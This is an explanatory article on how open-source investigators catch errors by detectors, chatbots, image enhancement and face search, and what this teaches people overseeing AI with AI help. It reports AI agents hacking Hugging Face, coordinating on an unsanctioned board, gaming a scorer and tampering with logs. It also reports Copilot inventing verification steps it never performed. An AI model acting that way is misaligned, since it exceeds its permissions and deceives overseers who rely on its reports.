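# How investigators catch tool errors, and what that teaches people who oversee AI with AI help

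## Verification work and AI-assisted oversight

Open-source investigation, which practitioners call OSINT (open-source intelligence), means finding and proving facts from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, videos, maps and satellite images. Much of it is verification, or establishing whether a claim, an image or a document is what somebody says it is. Reporters, fact-checkers and human rights researchers do this with software that finds, sorts and increasingly interprets the material. AI-assisted oversight is a newer activity, in which people use AI to help them judge the answers and behaviour of AI models. The tools in both fields are sometimes wrong, and the people using them have to catch the mistakes, usually without being able to see how the tool reached its answer.

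### Who verifies, and with what

Bellingcat, an independent collective of researchers and citizen journalists, is among the best-known practitioners of open source investigation. Its *Online Open Source Investigation Toolkit* sorts the field's software into twelve categories, including satellite maps, company registers, flight trackers and archiving programs. Large newsrooms also run their own desks. The BBC launched BBC Verify in 2023 with about 60 journalists, according to its launch statement, *Explaining the 'how'*. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that BBC Verify and BBC Arabic journalists went through footage of Hamas training sessions dating back to 2020 and located 14 sites around Gaza where the drills took place. Working out where someone took an image or video is called geolocation, and working out when they took it is called chronolocation.

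The news agency AFP has fact-checked since 2017. By 2023 it had 140 full-time fact-checking journalists and published in 26 languages, according to Bigot (2023), who assessed the desk for the International Fact-Checking Network, the field's standards body. Human rights groups have fewer people for verification. The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026) profiles eight investigators at Human Rights Watch. After an attack on a primary school in southern Iran, they spent a week checking scores of videos and photographs and comparing new satellite images with 25 years of older ones. They found that munitions had directly struck at least eight structures in the compound. Amnesty International relies partly on students at six partner universities to authenticate social media material.

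The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), and 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. More than half (53.3%) had built AI tools into their routine, and only 5.1% used none, down from 20% a year earlier. But the share expecting AI to take the lead in their work within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

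Reverse image search is one of the types of software fact-checkers use most, according to interviews with German and Ukrainian fact-checkers in *From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025). It finds other places on the web where a picture appears, which can expose an old photograph in a new story. But searching is no longer clearly separate from interpreting. Google Lens identifies objects and places within a picture, and Bellingcat's *Google Lens* entry notes that it now sometimes adds an overview written by AI.

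Detectors estimate whether a machine generated or altered an image. Many journalists meet them inside a browser extension with more than 140,000 users, developed by AFP, the University of Sheffield and others. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe how one part of it works. The user submits a link. The program extracts the text, pictures and video from the page and sends them to a set of separate services. One looks for matches among known fakes, another estimates how much of the text a machine wrote, and so on. For a picture, the program also recommends further tools, including a detector of synthetic images and a reader for provenance records. (Provenance is where an item came from: who made it, when and where, and how it reached the investigator.)

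Face search engines such as PimEyes look for other photographs of a person. GIJN describes how fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack tried to identify a man in uniform. US and UK outlets had presented him as a retired Russian general called back to fight in Ukraine. PimEyes found nothing for his face, but it identified two other people in the picture, and further work showed the man was a former border guard.

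Then there are chatbots, which will answer almost any question about a picture, including questions that they have no good way to answer.

### What an AI overseer does

An overseer is a person who judges, grades or investigates an AI model's output or behaviour. The assistant is the AI system that helps them do this.

Grading is the simplest form of the work, and it can be very close to fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people use online research to rate the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. Developers use such ratings to measure and train models. Participants rated only about 25 sentences an hour, and the researchers recruited for 800 hours of rating so that several people could judge each sentence.

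Other overseers read transcripts. Many current models work as agents, taking a series of actions on a computer to complete a task, and a final score can leave out much of how they did it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a transcript as the log of an agent's activity: the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tools it called and what those tools returned. The institute reads transcripts to guard against faults that would undermine its claims about what a model can do.

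Overseers occasionally have to investigate an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's premises by three people, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), says in his summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents used the board.

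Three people can't read everything that 1,200 agents wrote in a week. A commenter under the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators had to use AI to analyse the transcripts, but they probably had no alternative in six days.

One reason for using assistants is volume, and the other is that people may be worse at the task. In the Google DeepMind experiment, an AI rater that searched the web and weighed the evidence agreed with the reference labels on 87.7% of sentences, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. The participants were screened for general competence and had no special skill in fact-checking, so the gap is weak evidence of how AFP's staff would have done, but people like these participants often grade model output. OpenAI reports something similar from ordinary use. It has AI judges review conversations in which the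 user's mood worsened, and some of the faults the judges flagged seemed imperceptible to the users.

Researchers often call this approach scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean just getting through more material. They use their term only for using AI to help people supervise systems that may eventually surpass them.

### Tool errors, false sources and human slips

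A tool error is a wrong output from software that an investigator or overseer consults. One photograph is enough to show how it differs from the two things people most easily confuse with it.

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a case in which a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a photograph of a fire was real. The question was sensible, but Grok repeatedly answered that AI had generated the image. The photograph was genuine and showed a fire that destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, confirmed this by tracing the scene to a street near the station and matching its details to other reports and images.

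If someone had posted the same photograph with a caption placing the fire in Tel Aviv, the post would be a false source, and a search engine that returned it would have worked correctly. A reporter could also have found the right street and then typed the wrong city into the article. That would be a human error, which testing the software would not have prevented.

False sources and tool errors can occur together. Someone posted a video of the Glasgow fire with a Tel Aviv caption, and Grok, when asked about it, then also placed the fire in Tel Aviv. A tool error can also make a true source look false. According to an AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2025), Grok misidentified an AFP photographer's picture of an underfed girl in Gaza as one taken in Yemen nearly seven years earlier. A French member of parliament who had correctly posted the picture as one from Gaza was then accused of spreading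 disinformation.

An error can also be a false positive, where the tool flags something that is not there, or a false negative, where it misses something that is. Grok produced a false positive when it called the Glasgow photograph AI-made. Full Fact also recorded several false negatives, when two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT all mistook an AI-generated image of Earth for a real one from the Artemis II mission.

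A single accuracy figure can't replace separate counts of false positives and false negatives. For example, a detector might check 100 pictures, 10 of them AI-made and 90 genuine. If it flags 8 of the fakes and 9 of the genuine pictures, it has produced 2 false negatives and 9 false positives, and has judged 89 of the 100 correctly. But 9 of its 17 flags are wrong, so an editor who rejects every flagged picture throws out more genuine ones than fakes.

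Whether a tool produces more trouble through false positives or false negatives depends on the tool and the material. The Ukrainian team VoxUkraine told Solopova that in its experience false negatives were the bigger problem, because the tools were usually right about what they flagged but missed falsehoods that a person would easily catch. Reliability varies even within one product. Milner and colleagues report F1 scores for the models behind their program. F1 falls with both kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect tool. The best detector of machine-written text averages about 0.85, the classifier for 23 persuasion techniques averages about 0.24, and users see both models' output in tabs of the same window.

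All these counts depend on ground truth, the correct answer known from a source other than the tool under test. For the Glasgow photograph, it came from the street itself and from other images of the fire. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a test set of suspected deepfakes that circulated in 2024, needed ground truth for many items. Where a picture or clip had no obvious marks of AI, the team searched for its original source or for a professional fact-check, and judged how trustworthy that source was before assigning a label. Overseers often have less evidence. The reference labels in the Google DeepMind experiment came from other, more careful human raters, so "correct" there means agreement with the best available judgement, and some of the AI's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

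### The decision both groups face

Investigators and people who oversee AI with AI help must both decide whether to accept the output of a system that is usually right but whose workings they cannot fully inspect.

Checking a tool that is usually right can make results worse, because the reviewer may overturn correct answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 88 right. A reviewer who accepts every answer ends with 88 right. A reviewer who catches 6 of the 12 errors but overturns 10 of the 88 right answers ends with 84, despite having caught half of the mistakes. Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting a wrong answer that one would have avoided alone, and under-reliance for rejecting or ignoring a right one. They use complementarity for cases where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

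Tools meet the second condition to different degrees. No outsider can inspect how a search engine ranks its results, but anyone can open the pages it returns. Face search is more closed. GIJN warns that none of the face search services it lists is open about its methods. Chatbots are worse in one respect, because they may not give the same answer to the same question twice. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS contrast this with a founding rule of open-source work, that anyone using the same public material should be able to repeat the verification. They showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. It identified the scene when they asked neutrally, but when they told it that the picture might come from the Los Angeles fires, it agreed and supplied details to match.

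Investigators deal with closed tools by separating leads from evidence. A lead is an output that can guide a search but proves nothing by itself. Evidence is something another person can inspect, and it supports the claim whether or not they trust the tool that found it. Grok's answer about the Glasgow photograph would have been only a lead even if it had been right. The matched street is evidence because other people can inspect it, regardless of which program suggested Glasgow.

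How far that habit carries over to AI oversight is less certain, for two reasons. The first is that an AI assistant can be persuasive. A reverse image search only returns a list of pages, while an assistant gives well-written reasons that can be convincing even when its answer is wrong. Training may add to this. Jain and colleagues point out that when people can no longer judge a model's output reliably, their ratings risk rewarding what merely looks good. The model under evaluation may also work against the evaluation. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July incident spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

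The second reason is access to the physical world. A disputed photograph shows a street that exists, and there are usually witnesses, weather records and footage from other people's cameras. Investigators can't always get to them. Human Rights Watch works on countries its staff cannot enter, and Iran's internet blackout made even remote contact difficult. Still, the facts exist outside the tool, and some leave traces that no software produced. An overseer asking why an agent did something mostly has the transcript, the files the agent changed, and whatever the model writes when questioned. The overseer can sometimes run the model again under altered conditions, while an investigator can't rerun a past event, but the result is another transcript to read.

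## Four ways a tool misleads an investigator, and what exposed each

Tools mislead investigators in at least four ways. A detector can return the wrong verdict, for example by labelling a genuine photograph AI-made. A chatbot can invent parts of an explanation, such as a source, a date or a quotation. A program asked to sharpen a picture can add detail that the camera never recorded. A face search can return a different real person who resembles the one in the picture.

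### Wrong verdicts from detectors

In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war through five AI-image detectors. The images came from Reuters, the Associated Press, the New York Times, the Guardian and Google Earth, so the testers already knew where they came from. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report that ScamAI flagged six of the 15 as AI-generated (40%), ZeroGPT flagged three (20%), AI or Not flagged one (7%), and Hive and Sightengine flagged none. In total, 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.3%) were false positives.

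A clean score on 15 images doesn't prove much, because a detector that wrongly flags 18% of genuine pictures would still have about one chance in twenty of getting through 15 without a mistake. Hive had already failed on a more important item, a video that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted of himself in a café to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users circulated a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some took it as proof that he was dead. NewsGuard rejected the result because other images and videos from the same café matched the scene. Its staff suspect that a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background and set off the detector.

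People disagree about whether a light edit makes a picture "AI-generated". NewsGuard used AI tools to make two edited copies of each of its 15 images. One edit only improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the other changed the picture's meaning, for instance by adding smoke over a nuclear facility. ScamAI flagged 93% of the lightly edited copies, while Hive and Sightengine flagged 27%. ScamAI's co-founder said his model is meant to react to any AI filter, and Sightengine's founder said his base model is meant to flag only heavy editing. Both definitions are defensible, but a user who sees only the verdict doesn't know which one the tool uses.

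Sightengine's restraint also meant that it caught only five of the 15 copies with a changed meaning, whereas AI or Not caught all 15 and ZeroGPT caught 14. Trying several detectors did not help much either, since at least one of the five disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

The makers' explanations suggest that these tools are particularly unreliable on war photographs. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that false flags can result from resizing and compression, and also from unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which are common in pictures from conflict zones. Earlier tests found that editing or re-recording a file could also make a detector miss a fake. In February 2024, staff of WITNESS tried a set of free and low-cost detectors, as they describe in GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*. One detector recognised a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon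 but did not flag it after they cropped and rescaled it. Another flagged an AI-made robocall in Joe Biden's voice when they uploaded the downloaded file, but rated a re-recording of it "highly likely real".

Those detectors have probably changed since. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explains in Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that a detector goes out of date when its training data lacks newer kinds of generated images. A good score from last year is therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch this month's fakes. NewsGuard's results are more recent, but they cover only the free or cheapest version of each product.

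The harm from a 13.3% false-flag rate depends on how many of the incoming images are fake. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 13.3% of real images. It flags 45 of the 50 fakes, but also about 126 of the 950 real images. Only 45 of the about 171 flags, or 26%, are right.

If half of the 1,000 images were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and about 67 real images, and 87% of its flags would be right. In general, if *p* is the share of images that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of real images it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Statisticians call *p* the base rate. A vendor's accuracy figure can't include the base rate, because that depends on the customer's material.

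The rates NewsGuard measured make a large difference here. The table uses the same 1,000 images and 50 fakes, and again assumes that the detector catches 45 of them.

| Share of real images wrongly flagged | Real images flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (AI or Not) | 63 | 108 | 42% |
| 13.3% (all five together) | 126 | 171 | 26% |
| 20% (ZeroGPT) | 190 | 235 | 19% |
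| 40% (ScamAI) | 380 | 425 | 11% |

Even in the best of these rows, most flags are wrong. A flag is still useful for deciding which pictures to look at first, because 26% of flagged pictures are fake, compared with 5% of the whole pile.

### Invented explanations from chatbots

A detector returns a number, while a chatbot usually also explains how it reached its answer, and the explanation can be false too.

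In August 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of seven models: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers gave each model ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), only 14 answers in 280 queries got the location, date and photographer right. GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter. A fact-checker could have found the same information fairly quickly by running a reverse image search and following the links.

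The difference lies in how the two kinds of software search. A reverse image search reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures, and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. The chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched for those words, which also fit many other pictures. For example, o4-mini-high mistook a house in Morocco damaged by the September 2023 earthquake for one in Ukraine, apparently because a photograph of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv also fitted the description of a partly collapsed ceiling.

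Early mistakes also carried over into later steps. One of the ten photographs showed the floods of October 2024 in Valencia, Spain. Grok identified the European number plate and the style of the buildings, but it gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, and since the other clues looked European, it settled on floods in Venice. Each later step made sense given the one before. Perplexity used many of the same clues and got the Valencia photograph completely right, but it didn't get any of the other nine completely right.

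When researchers asked Copilot about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it made up the checks it reported. It said it had extracted the file's metadata, searched three image engines, used a Bellingcat tool that works from shadows, and looked through US copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The researchers knew this was false without repeating the searches, because they had uploaded a screenshot that contained no such metadata.

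All seven models also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it at Reuters or any other agency.

Full Fact ran a longer trial on live news. From February 2026, its reporters asked several chatbots a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing their own fact check, and asked again afterwards. The chatbots were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In August, Full Fact published an analysis listing 39 major errors from the first five months, but this count doesn't show how often the models were right.

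Some of the answers included exact details. ChatGPT said the video of the Glasgow fire matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. Two Gemini models misidentified a clip of a Corpus Christi procession in Poland, one as a protest in Southampton and the other as a protest by Polish farmers. Another answer, about King Charles III intervening in London's affairs, included links as evidence, but they led to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

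Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. Most people use the website, so the objection has some force. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it. By then, fact checks of many of the claims were online, and models in the trial had corrected themselves by citing those fact checks. The website may therefore have done better because its model was better or because the questions had become easier to answer. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. This matters because a model that can't open a post may be answering from the wording of the question alone.

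Newer models did somewhat better in the Tow Center test. GPT-5 beat its predecessor partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. In the Full Fact trial, the newest Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, still labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the error after the fact check appeared. Neither test covers the stronger models that Google and OpenAI have released since. If GPT-5 is a guide, finding the original picture will matter at least as much as reasoning well about what the picture shows.

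A company's chatbot can fail to recognise pictures made by the same company's software. In 2025 an image appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker charged in a corruption case and then in hiding, in Portugal. People trying to trace him asked Google's AI mode whether the image was real, and it answered that it was. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes how AFP's fact-checkers traced the image to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also wrongly identified as real an image of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, which AFP found Gemini had generated.

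The same problem occurs in text, where invented quotations can get past professional editors. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) notes that The New York Times attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. Such a summary is dangerous partly because it may be accurate, so an editor who knows the politician's views well has no reason to question it. Only a recording, a transcript or the politician's office can show whether he said it.

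Full Fact caught a similar error before publication while checking a claim that Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok's answer was right that Starmer had not, but it included a false claim that Mamdani had accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact check came out, Grok's answer no longer included the quotation, but it wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

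### Invented detail in enhanced images

In January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. X users asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it produced a clear picture of a bare face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that the picture spread within hours, together with the name Steve Grove. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, then received angry messages. He said that he was not in Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. People also targeted the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who is named Steve Grove.

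Reporters at the Star Tribune, NPR and elsewhere identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, which cleared both men. The source of the wrong name was unclear, so the picture may have accompanied the false accusation without causing it. Either way, the face in the picture was no use for identifying anyone.

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with one recorded brightness and colour. To enlarge it, a program has to replace each pixel with several smaller ones, but the original pixel doesn't determine their values. If its brightness is 40, four replacements could be 10, 30, 50 and 70, or all 40, or any other set that averages 40. To enlarge a face from 20 pixels wide to 320, the program has to supply 256 pixels for each one the camera recorded. An AI model chooses values that are typical of the pictures in its training data. The result is sharp and looks like a person, but many other faces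 would have left the same blurred original.

For the same reason, shrinking the enhanced face back to its original size and comparing it with the original image is a weak test. A bad mismatch would show that the program had changed something, but a good match would prove little, since a great many wrong faces would match equally well. Several frames of a video can sometimes supply real extra detail, because each one records the scene slightly differently, but a single still has no further detail to recover.

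A mask makes matters worse, because the camera records nothing of the skin underneath. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a clear picture can still be worthless for identification. A better model would probably produce a more convincing face, but the file would still lack the missing information.

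Police have made the same mistake. After a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University in September 2025, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, posted what it called a "much clearer image of the suspect". The German broadcaster DW compared it with the photograph the FBI had released. DW's *Fact check* (2025) lists a watch that the original did not show, a meaningless symbol on the cap, a distorted flag on the T-shirt and an extra person in the background. By then some users had compared the altered face with the police photograph of the arrested man, found that the ears and mouth differed, and concluded that the FBI was holding the wrong person. DW made a similar sharpened picture with ChatGPT to show how easily it could be done.

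### Lookalikes from face searches

Face recognition software converts a face into a numerical template, scores its similarity to each template in a database, and returns the faces with the highest scores. It normally returns somebody, even when the right person is not in the database.

The larger the database, the more closely the best wrong candidate resembles the person in the picture. Among tens of millions of strangers, the nearest may be someone whom the suspect's own acquaintances would confuse with him. FACES, the database that many Florida police forces search, held 38.5 million photographs in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Robert Dillon. Suppose that one stranger's photograph in a million would score high enough to convince an operator. A search of 10,000 photographs would then produce a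 false match about once in 100 searches, while a search of FACES would produce 38 or 39 on average. Fingerprint databases carry the same risk, as the FBI's mistaken match of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 showed.

A better algorithm gives fewer strangers high scores, but it can't find a culprit whose photograph is not in the database. In that case every candidate is wrong, whatever the scores, and the scores don't reveal that the culprit is missing. According to the complaint, a 93% score does not mean a 93% chance of having the right person, because it measures how close two templates are. Wilkins reports in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest* that police in Reno, Nevada, held Jason Killinger for 12 hours after a system flagged him as a "100 percent match".

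Investigators often try to confirm a match by showing photographs to a witness. According to the ACLU complaint, this usually repeats the error. The software picked the candidate because he resembles the culprit, and police then add photographs of other people chosen because they resemble the candidate. The candidate is therefore nearly always the closest to the person the witness saw, and an honest witness will tend to pick him. In more than half of the wrongful arrests the complaint counts, a witness had chosen the wrong person from such photographs.

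Dillon's case followed this pattern. He lives in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child in November 2023. Officers ran grainy surveillance images through face recognition, which returned his photograph as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked him out of a set of photographs. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), when police asked for a warrant they left out that an employee had described the suspect as a "regular", that Dillon had told them he had never been to the town, and that a search of licence-plate readers had found no trace of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but the distance is easy to check and should have raised doubts by itself.

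Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, trace how her name reached the police. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on it ran a face search and sent back her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned even less. The investigator wrote to them that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, which made a lead from a face search read like an identification by someone who knew her. Before her arrest, nobody looked at her social media posts from the period, which carried location tags in Oklahoma, where she lived.

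Police missed other warnings besides distance. Yu and Wessler note that Michael Oliver, unlike the suspect in his case, had tattoos covering both arms; that Porcha Woodruff, unlike the suspect in hers, was eight months pregnant; and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

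Counts of known wrongful arrests vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April, and by June the ACLU counted 15. The ACLU's list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud, so the total is now at least 16. The true number is almost certainly higher, since defendants who never learn that police used face recognition can't report it. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many searches police run. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, and several studies have found more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old.

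Osorio himself exposed the error by showing that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who also spent six months in jail, is suing over an arrest requested by police in Fargo, North Dakota. Her complaint alleges that they had no corroborating evidence either (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

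### Errors that show, and errors that need outside evidence

An investigator can catch some of these errors without special access, by carefully checking the output against the original or other available information. The sheriff's picture showed a watch that was missing from the FBI's original. Copilot reported metadata from a file that had none, and placed an earthquake in Myanmar at a cathedral in Moscow. Anyone who read Grok's reasoning could have seen that its Venice answer rested on a slogan on a shirt. Trevis Williams's height was obvious to anyone who met him.

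Other errors give no such sign. A detector's score of 96.9% looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The words attributed to Poilievre summarised his actual views, and a well-made enhanced face is as believable as a photograph. In these cases someone had to find evidence from outside the tool, such as other footage of the café or the developer who made the picture of Co.

Lookalikes are the hardest errors to catch by inspection, because the software selects them for their resemblance. An officer who compares the two faces again is likely to become more confident in the match. Training may not help enough, since the ACLU complaint cites average error rates of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated searches. The detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar, which they probably did. To clear her, the detectives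 needed to find out where she had been on the days of the frauds.

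## From a tool's answer to evidence

The face search that returned Kimberlee Williams's name gave police a reason to investigate her, but not to arrest her. Open-source investigators have a rule that a tool's output is only a lead until someone finds evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

One way to apply the rule is to delete the tool's answer from the file and look at what remains. The matched street in Glasgow would still be supported, but the case against Williams would have rested only on photographs of two women who looked alike.

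One published standard for work that may end up in court is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It lets investigators start from leads, and even from unverified assumptions, as long as they label them that way in the record. The labels matter because other people will rely on the file, as police relied on the word "recognized" in Williams's case.

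A tool's answer can still contain leads worth checking. In the Tow Center's test of chatbots, most of the models could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them pinpoint where the photographer had stood. A reporter can then look for those signs on the street. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that a chatbot's reasoning is useful when it provides "a place or a clue you can go verify".

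A tool's output can look like evidence when it is only a lead. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes how people used heatmaps, coloured overlays that supposedly mark the suspicious parts of a picture, to discredit authentic photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A heatmap looks scientific, but anyone who doubts the program that made it has nothing else to examine. The photographs came from a named photographer and a wire service, and a sceptic could contact both. Celine Samson, who heads online verification at the Philippine newsroom VERA Files (2025), tells her team never to base a fact check on one tool, although a second tool helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

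### Saving the item and finding its earliest copy

Investigators save the item before they know whether it is genuine, because it may soon disappear. OHCHR warns that graphic material can be the best proof of a crime but is also among the material most likely to disappear from social media. It advises investigators to collect the most reliable version available and keep looking for a better one.

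For use in court, the investigator saves at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Ideally, the investigator also saves the embedded pictures and videos, their metadata, any relevant comments, and a note of who collected the material and when. The investigator then calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing the file would change its hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since collection, but not that the material was genuine to begin with. The investigator analyses a copy and leaves the original untouched.

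Investigators next trace the item back as far as possible, because captions change as copies spread. In *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook* for journalists and aid workers, Wardle lists four things to establish: whether the item is the original, who uploaded it, when it was made and where. She tells journalists to start by assuming the content is wrong. One of her examples is a playlist of 13 YouTube videos that the US Senate Intelligence Committee released after the 2013 chemical attack on East Ghouta in Syria. Several came from a channel that regularly republished other people's videos, and Félim McMahon of the news agency Storyful had to track down the originals.

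An earlier copy of a video can immediately disprove a claim about what it shows. After the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, a video circulated that supposedly showed the nuclear site at Fordo. Eurovision News Spotlight's *U.S. strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* used reverse image search to trace it to a news report about Israeli strikes near Tartous in Syria, dated 16 December 2024, about six months before the US strikes.

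Finding no earlier copy proves much less than finding one. The original may no longer be online, or people may have shared it in private messages before anyone posted it publicly. OHCHR therefore prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online".

### Finding out who is behind it

An investigator checking a witness's video tries to reach the person who uploaded it. Wardle suggests asking where they stood, what they could see and what camera they used. People who did not film the video often admit it when asked, and the investigator can compare the others' answers with the file's metadata and with street-level imagery. If the uploader doesn't reply, their earlier posts may still show whether they were in the country at the time.

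Checking websites and organisations takes a different method, lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 academic historians and 25 Stanford first-year students judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical bodies. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

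Every fact-checker rated the Academy as more reliable. Half of the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. On a 0-to-2 scale of how well they understood the College, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The historians were careful readers, but most never looked into the organisation behind the article. Seven of the ten commented on the references at the bottom, and several took them as a reason to trust the article. The fact-checkers left the page after 32 seconds on average. One spent eight seconds there before searching for the organisation's name. When he returned, he noticed a phrase about not singling out any group and understood that the phrase referred partly to gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

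A second task used minimumwage.com, a site that presented itself as the work of a non-profit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, as did six of the historians and 40% of the students. One historian searched for the site's name but typed it as separate words, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

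A chatbot's answer often has the features that reassured the historians, such as an authoritative tone and a list of references. Rereading it more carefully doesn't help much. The user has to open the links, check that the pages contain the claim, and find out who runs them. The false answer about King Charles that Full Fact recorded would have failed the last check, because its links led to fake news articles.

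The study was small, and the task was close to the fact-checkers' daily work. Lateral reading also depends on other people having written about the source, as they had about both organisations. There may be nothing to read about a video posted an hour ago, and the investigator then has to work from what the picture shows.

### Fixing the place and time

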